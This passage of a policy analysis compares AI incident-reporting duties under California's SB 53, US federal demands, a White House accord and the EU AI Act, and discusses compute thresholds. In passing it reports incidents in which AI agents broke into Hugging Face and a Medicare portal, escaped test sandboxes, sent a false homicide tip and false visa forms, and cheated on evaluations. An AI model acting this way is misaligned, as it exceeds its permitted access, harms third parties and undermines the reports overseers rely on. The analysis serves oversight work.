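California has apparently not published a count of the incident reports it has received under SB 53. No public record shows that a developer reported any of the 2026 incidents under the law or that the attorney general took action over any of them. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so developers may have filed some without the public knowing.

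The first official summary is due from 1 January 2027 and will contain only anonymised, combined information. Even a count of incidents would be useful. OpenAI alone told more than 100 organisations that its agents had acted outside users' intentions, so a count of zero would be good evidence that the law defines an incident too narrowly to inform the government.

Officials were still working out how to run the system a year after the law passed. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by a large group led by Scott Singer, lists how to sort incident information among California's initial design choices. It also concludes that the state will need to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One contributor now works at the Office of Emergency Services, and others have moved to Anthropic and OpenAI.

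OpenAI also asked for a stronger law in August, the month after the Hugging Face attack, saying SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The legislature does not appear to have acted on the request.

Even with a stronger definition, California would still rely on companies to report honestly. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check compliance, and that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The criticism seems right, and the year's events suggest that the media will often learn of an incident only when a developer or victim announces it.

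Whistleblowers may be the best of these sources. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general, with reasonable cause, that the company broke the law. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally, with monthly updates on what the company has done. An employee who thought OpenAI's lawyers were wrong not to report an incident could use either route. But employees could not have exposed the Philadelphia tip in August, because apparently nobody at Anthropic had seen it.

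### The federal demand of 9 October

On the day Anthropic published its account of the Philadelphia tip and the visa applications, the Super Intelligence Force issued a statement to the whole industry. The task force said that notifying the government and repairing the damage was "not optional" and called this a critical national security obligation. According to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, companies had to report incidents immediately and cooperate with the affected institutions and law enforcement. The task force also expected companies to compensate anyone they had harmed.

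Neither RMF24's account nor Aydogan's mentions a law the task force relied on. Both note that the statement set no penalties, and Aydogan adds that it gave no means of enforcement. The government generally needs a statute to force a private company to hand over information, even when it calls disclosure a national security obligation. The Biden administration used the Defense Production Act to demand reports on frontier models, and President Trump could perhaps do the same, but there is no public sign that he has.

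The accounts of the statement also omit most of what a company would need to know to comply: what counts as an incident, how soon "immediately" is, and which office should receive reports. The demand may not have changed Anthropic's behaviour much, since the company had told the State Department about the visa forms the day before.

Still, companies have reasons to take the demand seriously. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate late notification. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the FTC, which sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands five days after the warning. The federal government is also a large customer and can choose other suppliers. Such pressure can work quickly, but officials can apply it unevenly. A company in favour with the White House may have less to fear than a rival that reports the same incident, and the next administration could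 drop the demand.

Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the task force's vice chairs, is responsible for turning the demand into a working process. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Michael's system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. The first three are mostly done by outsiders to a company or its model. Unless the "other" category is broad, the system could leave out the kind of event that prompted it, in which the company's own model caused the problem.

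The charter that the task force adopted on 15 October gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. The task force also commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists "model control and accountability" as one of the study's three subjects. Stan, citing Bloomberg, reports that no new laws or rules were discussed at the meeting. Michael's system will therefore probably be voluntary at first, but it could still help by giving companies a single place to send a warning, which OpenAI lacked in Australia.

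The Justice Department set up its own task force on 5 November. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the task force's targets as foreign states, criminal organisations and people or companies engaged in fraud. The task force could conceivably pursue a developer that lied about an incident, but its stated purpose is to stop bad actors from manipulating AI, and most of the 2026 incidents involved no such actor.

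### The accord and its deadlines

The White House accord of 29 September is a separate commitment that leading AI companies signed voluntarily. According to Stan, Trump has called it "morally binding", which suggests that it is not legally binding. On 3 December, administration officials met the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) and set dates for carrying it out, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026).

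The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 to monitor the safety of their models. By the same date, they are to announce a process for internal controls that ensure "models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". They committed to having minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have an independent committee of each company's board meet by then to review compliance.

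These promises deal with slow detection more directly than the state deadlines do. The failures at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal both involved unexpected access to other people's systems, and an auditor who read transcripts regularly might have found either one sooner. But the companies hire the auditors themselves, and none of the milestones announced in December requires a company to tell the government, a victim or the public what its auditor finds.

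The accord could still acquire some legal force, because the FTC might be able to treat a false claim of compliance as deceptive.

If a developer discovered in March 2027 that its agents had been sending false forms to a federal agency, and told nobody until May, it would plainly have defied the October demand. Officials could criticise it, cancel contracts or ask the FTC to investigate. It might also have broken its promises under the accord, so its auditor and board committee could object. California's and New York's attorneys general could sue only if the false forms amounted to a critical safety incident, which they almost certainly would not if nobody was hurt. State law would therefore probably not require the developer to disclose the kind of incident that the White House most wanted to hear about in October.

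### Attempts to override the state laws

While demanding reports from the industry, the federal government was also trying to limit the states' power to regulate AI. A federal law can override, or pre-empt, state laws on the same subject. In July 2025 the Trump administration backed a moratorium on state AI regulation in a budget bill, but the proposal failed. In December 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to develop a national framework that would include pre-emption, and in March 2026 the White House published one that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The law firm Goodwin found in a review that spring that these efforts had done little to slow state regulation.

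Illinois passed its law a few months later. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, places bills in Michigan and Massachusetts in the same group and describes an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. Neither the December order nor the March framework can repeal a state law by itself. Congress could, but there is no public sign that it has passed a general override or a federal duty to report AI incidents. Democrats won new majorities in the November elections, according to Engadget, which expects them to investigate the AI companies' recent conduct. They may also be less willing to give the White House the pre-emption it wants.

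Some supporters of lighter regulation want to keep the reporting duties. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the centre-right American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Congress could follow that advice by replacing the states' separate reporting duties with a single national one. If it overrode the state laws without replacing them, American governments would lose the only incident reports they can currently compel from frontier developers by statute.

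California and New York have already prepared for a federal system. California's SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the state's reporting rules if its reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent and it is intended to address catastrophic risk. A developer that chooses the alternative violates California law if it fails to meet the federal standard. Guidance that the federal government could not enforce might therefore become enforceable in California. Michael's system could qualify if it produced sufficiently strict written standards.

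California could lose information when developers follow the federal alternative, because that alternative does not have to require reports to the state. New York avoided this by requiring developers that follow an approved federal standard to send its office the same reports at the same time.

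## The European Union's incident reports and information requests

The EU AI Act combines powers that American law keeps apart. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents, and the European Commission can send binding questions to one company or many without first suspecting a violation. The Commission's AI Office handles both the reports and the questions. The duties for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, began on 2 August 2025, but the powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Most of the known incidents of 2026 happened between those dates, when companies had duties but the Commission could not yet compel answers or impose fines.

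### What developers have to report

The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the Commission can designate others. Under Article 52, which Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* reproduces, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting this condition or of learning that it will. The Commission should therefore learn of a large model while the company is still developing it, but may not learn what the model can do.

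Article 55 requires the company to evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks and protect it from theft. The company must also "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible ways to correct them, according to the text on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary document meant to help companies show that they comply. It replaces the vague phrase "without undue delay" with deadlines, which start when a company becomes aware that its model was involved.

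| What the model led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company has to report even if it only thinks its model is reasonably likely to have caused the harm. It then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

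If the Hugging Face break-in counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI had until 25 July to report it, five days after it confirmed its agents' role. The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes a Commission official saying that both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before making them public. OpenAI went public on 21 July, so by this account it met the deadline. Anthropic identified its three breaches on 24 July and published them on 30 July, one day after its five-day deadline, so the official's statement doesn't establish whether it reported them on time.

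Like the deadlines in California and New York, these do nothing about slow detection.

The Code also requires companies to submit a detailed report on each systemic-risk model before releasing it in the EU, though they can sometimes submit it a few weeks late. The report describes the model, its evaluation results, the company's safeguards and why the company considers the remaining risks acceptable. Companies generally have to give the AI Office an unredacted copy, and they must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. Of the schemes now in force, this comes closest to a full duty to disclose capabilities. But it covers only models that companies release, so OpenAI would not have had to write a report on the research model behind most of the Hugging Face activity.

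### Signatories, non-signatories and smaller models

OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code, according to Punto Informatico. The Commission writes in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that most of the relevant companies have signed. Meta said in July 2025 that it would not sign.

| | Systemic-risk model, company signed the Code | Systemic-risk model, company did not sign | Model without systemic risk |
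|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents | Report without undue delay, normally within the Code's deadlines | Report without undue delay | No duty under Article 55 |
| Evaluations and risks | Full model report before release | Must carry out and document evaluations, and show that its methods are adequate | Basic technical documentation |
| Requests for information | Must answer | Must answer | Must answer |

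The Code is not legally binding. A signatory that takes eight days to report a cyberattack does not automatically break the Act, but it loses its easiest way of proving that it complied, and the Commission takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. Article 55, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires a company that did not sign to show "alternative adequate means of compliance". Such a company could argue that eight days was reasonable, and if the Commission disagreed, it would have no agreed deadline to cite.

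The provider of a smaller model must still keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. But if the model hacks a hospital, Article 55 does not require the provider to report it. The Commission could demand the facts only if it learned of the hack some other way. The Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, include a duty to report serious incidents. In July 2026 the EU postponed those rules to December 2027 and August 2028.

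### The power to ask, test and fine

Under Article 91, the Commission may send a company a request for information (RFI), which can cover the documents the Act requires the company to keep and anything else "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". In the RFI, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. The Commission doesn't need to suspect a breach to check compliance, so it can use RFIs for a sector-wide inquiry or a case investigation. It also faces no limit on the number of recipients like the one in the Paperwork Reduction Act.

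An RFI under Article 91 can be sent only to a model's provider. METR and Irregular are useful witnesses to several of the 2026 incidents, but Article 91 does not cover them unless they provide models of their own.

Article 92 lets the AI Office test a model itself when the answers to an RFI are insufficient or when it wants to investigate systemic risks. The detailed rules are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect in August. The Commission can ask for a model's weights, its source code, the computers that host it and every level of access the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off logging that would reveal what the testers are doing. These terms are much stronger than those METR had when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

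METR's list of what a thorough incident inquiry requires is a good test of these powers. The Commission could run the model under Article 92 and demand transcripts and relevant training data under Article 91. Its power to interview staff is less clear. WTOP News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the Commission reserves the right to interview employees during investigations. But the legal analysis on Mondaq describes interviews and inspections as powers over AI systems, such as a chatbot built by the model's own developer, rather than over models. If that is right, the Commission could question OpenAI's staff about ChatGPT more easily than about who read the alerts before the Hugging Face break-in. The FTC, by contrast, can require testimony through a civil investigative demand.

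The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. Article 101 allows fines for breaking the Act's rules, ignoring an RFI, answering one incorrectly or incompletely, refusing an order to correct a problem, and refusing access to a model. Negligence is enough for a fine, even without intent to mislead. Before imposing a fine, the Commission sends the company its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to reply. In urgent cases, the Commission can block a model from the EU market before opening formal proceedings.

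The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). It is less clear whether the Commission can fine a company for conduct that ended before August 2026. The duty to report already existed then, but a company would argue that the power to fine did not. An RFI avoids this timing problem because a misleading answer given in November 2026 is a new offence, even if the question concerns events in July 2026.

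### The requests of August and November 2026

The Commission sent its first requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq. It asked one group of companies about safety and security. It asked another group about copyright, because those companies had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

Accounts differ on how many companies received each set of questions. Mondaq gives "more than 30" for the copyright requests alone, while an AFP report on Boursorama (2026) gives that figure for both subjects combined. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that about ten companies had received the safety questions and about 20 the copyright ones, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Her numbers add up to about 30, so "more than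 30" is probably the total for both. Several reports presented the requests as a response to the summer's incidents, which is misleading for the roughly two-thirds of recipients that were asked about copyright.

The safety questions covered security, evaluation by outside experts and monitoring after release. The Commission sent guidance on outside evaluation with the questions. It did not name any recipients until 9 October, when Virkkunen told the German news agency dpa that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies (finanzen.at, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026).

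Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacking. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Euronews linked the requests for information to the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's three breaches, and said the AI Office had sent them because the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. Punto Informatico wrote that the AI Office had acted on the advice of its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, so this account suggests a second round of requests that month.

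Virkkunen's own statements point to a different sequence. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), she told the panel on 9 October that the first requests had already gone to the leading developers, and that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. One month later, she briefed four journalists in Lisbon. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reports that she said all the companies had answered the August requests, and that on 6 November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents.

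Euronews was therefore probably describing the August RFIs, which asked about containment in general. The detailed incident questions followed in November. A separate request in October is possible, but Virkkunen did not mention one in Lisbon.

Calling an RFI an "investigation" may be inaccurate, because an RFI can precede a formal investigation. In Lisbon, Virkkunen spoke of opening investigations as something the Commission could still do. On 31 July, officials had said they would see whether they needed to "follow up more formally" on the incidents. The Commission sent its specific questions 98 days later, 96 days after its new powers took effect.

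### Reports without an overall picture

In November the Commission asked basic questions: how many incidents had happened, what kinds had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed afterwards. Virkkunen said the Commission had received incident reports but did not have the full picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* reports that she also said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that companies were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing.

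Virkkunen's remark about the press is poor evidence that either company hid anything, because she did not name the cases. A company might have broken the law, but there are more innocent explanations. A company cannot report an event it has not discovered. Virkkunen also told the journalists that companies must always report any incident, but Article 55 covers only serious ones, so Anthropic could reasonably have decided that incomplete visa forms and a tip caught by a spam filter did not qualify.

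It is better evidence that a reporting duty needs follow-up powers. An incident report describes one event, so even an excellent report on the Hugging Face break-in would not have revealed that another OpenAI agent had entered the Medicare portal a month earlier. A regulator that wants to know the total number of incidents has to ask for it. An RFI can also cover incidents that were not serious enough to report, as long as the Commission can explain why it needs the information to assess compliance.

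The fine for negligent answers gives a company a reason to search its records when the Commission asks how many incidents there were, since a careless search could lead to an incomplete answer and a penalty. A reporting deadline that runs from discovery gives it less reason to search, because a company that rarely looks for incidents can comply by promptly reporting whatever it happens to find.

A careful company can still get the number wrong, since even Anthropic's search in July missed a breach. The Commission should therefore ask how many transcripts a company has, what share it searched and what behaviour it searched for. Without those details, the company that searched most thoroughly could look the worst because it found more incidents. The list of questions that Virkkunen described includes none of these.

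The Commission could also argue that the words "keep track of" in Article 55 require developers to monitor for incidents as well as report them. On this reading, a developer that leaves test transcripts unread for months might not be keeping track of incidents. No court has ruled on the argument, and a company could reply that it can keep track only of incidents it knows about.

The choice of recipients is harder to defend. Virkkunen said other companies had also had incidents, but she described the November questions as going only to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission will therefore learn more about the two developers that have already disclosed the most. An obvious alternative was to send the questions to the roughly ten companies that received the safety questions in August. The FTC's demands have the same problem, but the FTC can at least cite the Paperwork Reduction Act as a reason.

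Limited staff may be part of the reason. About 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety before the enforcement powers took effect, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Commission has since announced 38 more staff to monitor AI companies, but in November it was still analysing the answers to its August questions.

The Commission has other sources. It has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, and businesses that build products on a model can file a complaint against its provider. Bystanders harmed by an agent, such as the German wiki, do not have that right. The scientific panel can alert the AI Office to a risk or ask it to send an RFI. The Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page lists Hjalmar Wijk as a member. He was one of the three outside researchers who went to OpenAI's offices to examine the Hugging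 Face break-in, so he has seen this kind of evidence, but his agreement with OpenAI may limit what he can pass on.

### Whether the Act covers models in testing

A developer could object to questions about many of these incidents by arguing that the Act does not apply to testing. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the company places it on the market. Under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), placing a model on the market means supplying it for the first time for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity. OpenAI never intended to supply its research model to anyone. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* adds that the definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach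 the market. On this reading, Article 55 never applied to OpenAI's research model, regardless of what it did to Hugging Face.

Punto Informatico quotes a Commission official who accepts part of this argument. The official said that the Commission will not apply the rules during the test phase, but that they do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as the official says happened with Hugging Face. This policy is sensible but hard to find in the Act, because the definition depends on supply, and a developer does not supply an agent to the victim whose server it breaks into. If the Act begins to apply when a model escapes, it also oddly requires a company to report that its sandbox failed without having required the company to build a better one.

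The Commission has better arguments in the text of the Act, since lawmakers evidently did not see a company's internal work on models as entirely outside its scope. Article 55 requires companies to address risks that may come from a model's "development" as well as its release and use. Recital 115, part of the Act's introductory explanation, calls for a report when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". Recital 97 exempts some models that a company uses purely internally, but says that those with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The duty to notify the Commission about a large model can also begin before release.

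Companies would answer that a recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override it, and that "development" could refer to how a company made a model that it later sold. I find this fairly convincing for a model that never reaches the market, but less so for one that the company later releases, because the company then has to account for the risks that arose while it was making the model.

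The exemption also covers only testing before release. Claude Haiku 4.5, which reportedly sent the false homicide tip in July 2026, had been on sale since October 2025, so the exemption would not protect Anthropic's test. Nor would it protect OpenAI's testing of GPT-5.6 Sol if that model was already available in Europe when it took part in the Hugging Face break-in. Article 2(8) also excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption. Anthropic deliberately ran the homicide-tip test on real websites, so it might lose the exemption on that ground too. OpenAI could argue that its agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox, and that an accident does not turn a laboratory test into a real-world one.

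Together, the limits on severity and on testing can exclude almost every incident. The homicide tip came from a released model but probably did too little harm to be a serious incident. The Hugging Face break-in may have done enough harm, but most of the activity came from a model that was never on the market.

The dispute will probably affect the Commission's power to fine companies more than its power to question them. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models in the EU, so the Commission can ask about escapes during testing as evidence of how well they secure and monitor the models they sell. A company could refuse on the ground that the information is not "necessary", but it would risk a fine and bad publicity. Both companies answered the August requests. The Commission acknowledges in its *General FAQ* that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively,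 and the court may not rule on the dispute until the Commission tries to punish a company. The EU's lawmakers could settle the matter sooner by applying the duty to report incidents from the start of training.

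## Scope and timing when models change within months

A company's answers to a regulator describe its models as they were on a particular date. Frontier developers replace their models so often that the answers may be out of date before officials finish reading them. A law that defines frontier models by a fixed amount of computation also goes out of date, because developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with less computation.

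### How old the answers get

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines scores from many tests into one index of model capability. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top model on this index has changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the median leader lasted about seven weeks. If the FTC served a 6(b) order with the usual 45-day deadline on the day a new model took the lead, the answer would arrive about four days before the next model took the lead.

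This comparison overstates the problem somewhat, because a model that loses the lead usually stays in use and the new leader may be only slightly better. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which describes the method behind the index, found that the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other on a scale where the frontier was advancing by 0.55 units a year, so the tenth was less than five months behind the first. Some apparent changes of leader may also result from rescoring. The website Globaia notes that Epoch refits the whole index as it adds models and tests, which can move earlier scores by a few points.

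Growth in ability is a better guide to how quickly an answer becomes outdated. Ho and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that the doubling time of METR's time horizon fell from seven months to four in 2024. At the faster rate, the horizon grows by about 30% in 45 days and eightfold in a year, compared with about 16% and a little more than threefold at the slower rate. Both rates are extrapolated from software tasks, and METR can no longer measure the best models reliably. Denain and Barry found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability in their April 2026 report, listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so the faster rate is probably more accurate.

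The FTC's study of AI partnerships took far longer than 45 days. The agency announced the orders on 25 January 2024, and the companies were still providing information in September, according to the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The Commission voted to release the staff report on 17 January 2025, the date on the *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025). The public therefore waited 358 days, about seven times a model's median stay at the top of Epoch's index. At a four-month doubling time, the best model's time horizon would have grown almost eightfold in that time. The newest confidential information in the report was at least 109 days old by the vote.

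In December 2020, the FTC ordered nine social media and video companies to explain how they used personal data. It announced the resulting report on 19 September 2024, about 45 months later, according to Hunton's *FTC Publishes Staff Report on Data Practices of Social Media* (2024). The Record's *FTC* adds that the report reflected the companies' practices in 2019 and 2020, although the agency said many were still in use.

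A one-off inquiry can therefore still be useful if it asks about things that change slowly. Partnership contracts may last for years, and a transcript from May 2026 will still show in 2028 which alerts OpenAI's staff ignored. Evaluation results lose their value much faster. The agency can also use the answers before it publishes anything, so the 358 days measure only the public's wait.

An order stays useful longer if it covers models that a company has not yet announced. In April 2026 Anthropic said that its Claude Mythos Preview could find software flaws by itself. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the model's release. If the FTC had served an order on 1 March that asked only about released models, the company's answers would have arrived in mid-April with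 nothing about Mythos. An order that also asked about models in training or internal testing could have given the government some warning.

### How a compute threshold goes out of date

Better algorithms and training data let developers reach the same capability with less computation. If the amount required falls by a factor of *r* each year, a capability that needs 10^26 operations now will need 10^26 ÷ *r*^t after *t* years. With a threefold improvement each year, it needs 10^26 ÷ 9 after two years, or about 1.1 × 10^25. With a sixfold improvement, it needs 10^26 ÷ 36, or about 2.8 × 10^24, which is below both California's threshold of 10^26 and the EU's threshold of 10^25.

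| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Operations needed after one year | Operations needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 3× | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6× | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 10× | 10^25 | 10^24 |
| 50× | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 |

Nobody knows which row is right. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates near 3× or 4× a year. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is 6×, with a range of 1× to 50×. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists published estimates from about 1.1× to 300×, and its author guesses 10×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* covers how quickly it gets cheaper for followers to reproduce an existing capability, which is the rate that matters most for a threshold. Its author expects about 20× over the next year, with an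 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

The estimates differ so much partly because companies rarely say how much computation they used. Ho and colleagues had enough data on only three families of Meta's LLaMA models to measure how capability rises with computation. Two imply yearly improvements of 4× to 5×, and the third implies 20×. A regulator that collected computation figures and evaluation results from every developer could make a much better estimate and use it to update its own threshold.

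Small developers may benefit less from algorithmic improvements than large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) removed or replaced individual innovations in small models and measured how much extra computation each change required. An earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but these experiments could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scales. Most of the rest seems to come from innovations that help more as training runs grow. But Epoch AI points out that the researchers extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude. The experiments also used far less computation than 10^25 operations, so they are weak evidence that a developer just below California's threshold would benefit less.

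Developers can also stay below a threshold without any general improvement in efficiency. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its computing budget. Fine-tuning an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A model can also perform better when it uses more computation for each answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing regimes that use training thresholds and finds that none imposes duties based on this computation.

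A legislature that wants to keep track of models with a particular dangerous capability has to lower its threshold as efficiency improves, but one that wants to follow only the leading developers may have to raise it. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing budgets of notable models grow by 4.1× a year. At that rate, a leading training run could be about 17 times larger after two years, and a fixed threshold would start to cover companies far behind the frontier. A legislature also can't keep lowering the threshold indefinitely. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governing AI through computation would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. A reporting duty would become impractical sooner, because no agency could process reports from everyone who owned a few such chips.

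### Whom the rules should cover

Laws could instead define their scope by what a model can do, or by the developer's revenue or research spending. Three hypothetical cases show what each approach would miss. A small developer with little revenue uses 2 × 10^25 operations to match an older frontier model. Another company releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. A third company has large revenues but keeps its best model for its own staff.

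| Basis for the rule | Small developer with an efficient model | Open-weight release | Large company with an internal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 operations | Missed | Covers the original developer if the training run was large enough | Covered if the duty starts with training |
| Capability above a set level | Covered if someone tests the model | Covered if someone tests it before release; modified versions need new tests | Covered if the company tests the model and reports the result |
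| Revenue above $500 million | Missed | Covered only if the company is large | Covered |
| Research spending above a set level | Missed unless investors fund it heavily | Covered only if the company spends enough | Covered, even if the company sells nothing |

The main advantage of computation as a threshold is practical. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* notes that computation is relatively easy to define, measure and verify, and that a high threshold automatically exempts smaller developers. A company also knows before training starts roughly how much computation it will use, but learns the model's capabilities later. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that the burden is small because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the researcher Sara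 Hooker, who considers fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between computation and risk keeps changing.

Both views can be right, since a poor measure of danger can still help regulators decide which developers to ask for information. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes thresholds as a compromise between what policymakers care about and what they can measure. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that this compromise worked better when developers improved models mainly through larger initial training runs, because a regulator could track the chips and energy involved and roughly predict the result. That becomes harder as more of the improvement comes from other methods.

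A capability rule would address the government's actual concern, but it needs a dependable test. If a law had covered every model with a time horizon above 16 hours, whether it applied to GPT-5.6 Sol would have depended on how METR treated cheating, because METR's estimates fell on both sides of that line. Small developers may not be able to afford such tests, and a large company could avoid testing a model it uses only internally. A capability rule therefore works better as a trigger for extra reports from companies that already must test their models.

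In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that frontier AI laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or their uses. The false homicide tip supports this approach, because a rule that covered the whole company would have applied even if the small model that reportedly sent the tip fell below California's threshold. Revenue is a crude way to choose companies, though, because it could include a supermarket chain that trains no models and miss a new laboratory that has raised billions but earned nothing. Spending on AI development is a better measure, but the law would have to define it carefully because companies could book engineers' salaries under another heading.

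The best rule would probably combine these criteria with "or" rather than "and". A company escapes California's penalties if it falls below either the computing threshold or the revenue threshold. An alternative would cover any company that spent heavily on developing frontier models or carried out a very large training run. A small developer that met neither condition could have a much lighter duty to notify the government if a recognised test showed a dangerous capability. The small developer in the example would still escape this duty if nobody tested its model, but the government could itself test models already on the market.

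Reports on open-weight models need to come early because the developer cannot withdraw every copy and usually cannot see how people use them. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less. The government could learn from a report before release what to prepare for. Reports of later incidents would have to come from whoever runs the model or notices the damage.

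### Keeping the information and rules current

Repeated orders are the simplest way to update the answers. Suppose each answer describes the company on the day it received the order and arrives 45 days later. With yearly orders, the government's latest information would be between 45 and 410 days old, averaging about seven and a half months. With quarterly orders, the average would be about three months. If capabilities doubled every four months, they would grow nearly fourfold over the average yearly delay, but only about 1.7-fold over the average quarterly one. Quarterly orders would cost more, and many answers would barely change.

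Companies could instead update their answers when something important happens, such as the start of a very large training run, a test result above a set level or the first internal use of a new model. This might not produce many reports. The lead changed seventeen times between February 2024 and mid-2026, or about seven times a year across the industry, although an agency would also want reports on some models that never took the lead. But event triggers depend on the company noticing the event, and they can miss a series of small improvements. A short yearly report would catch some of those.

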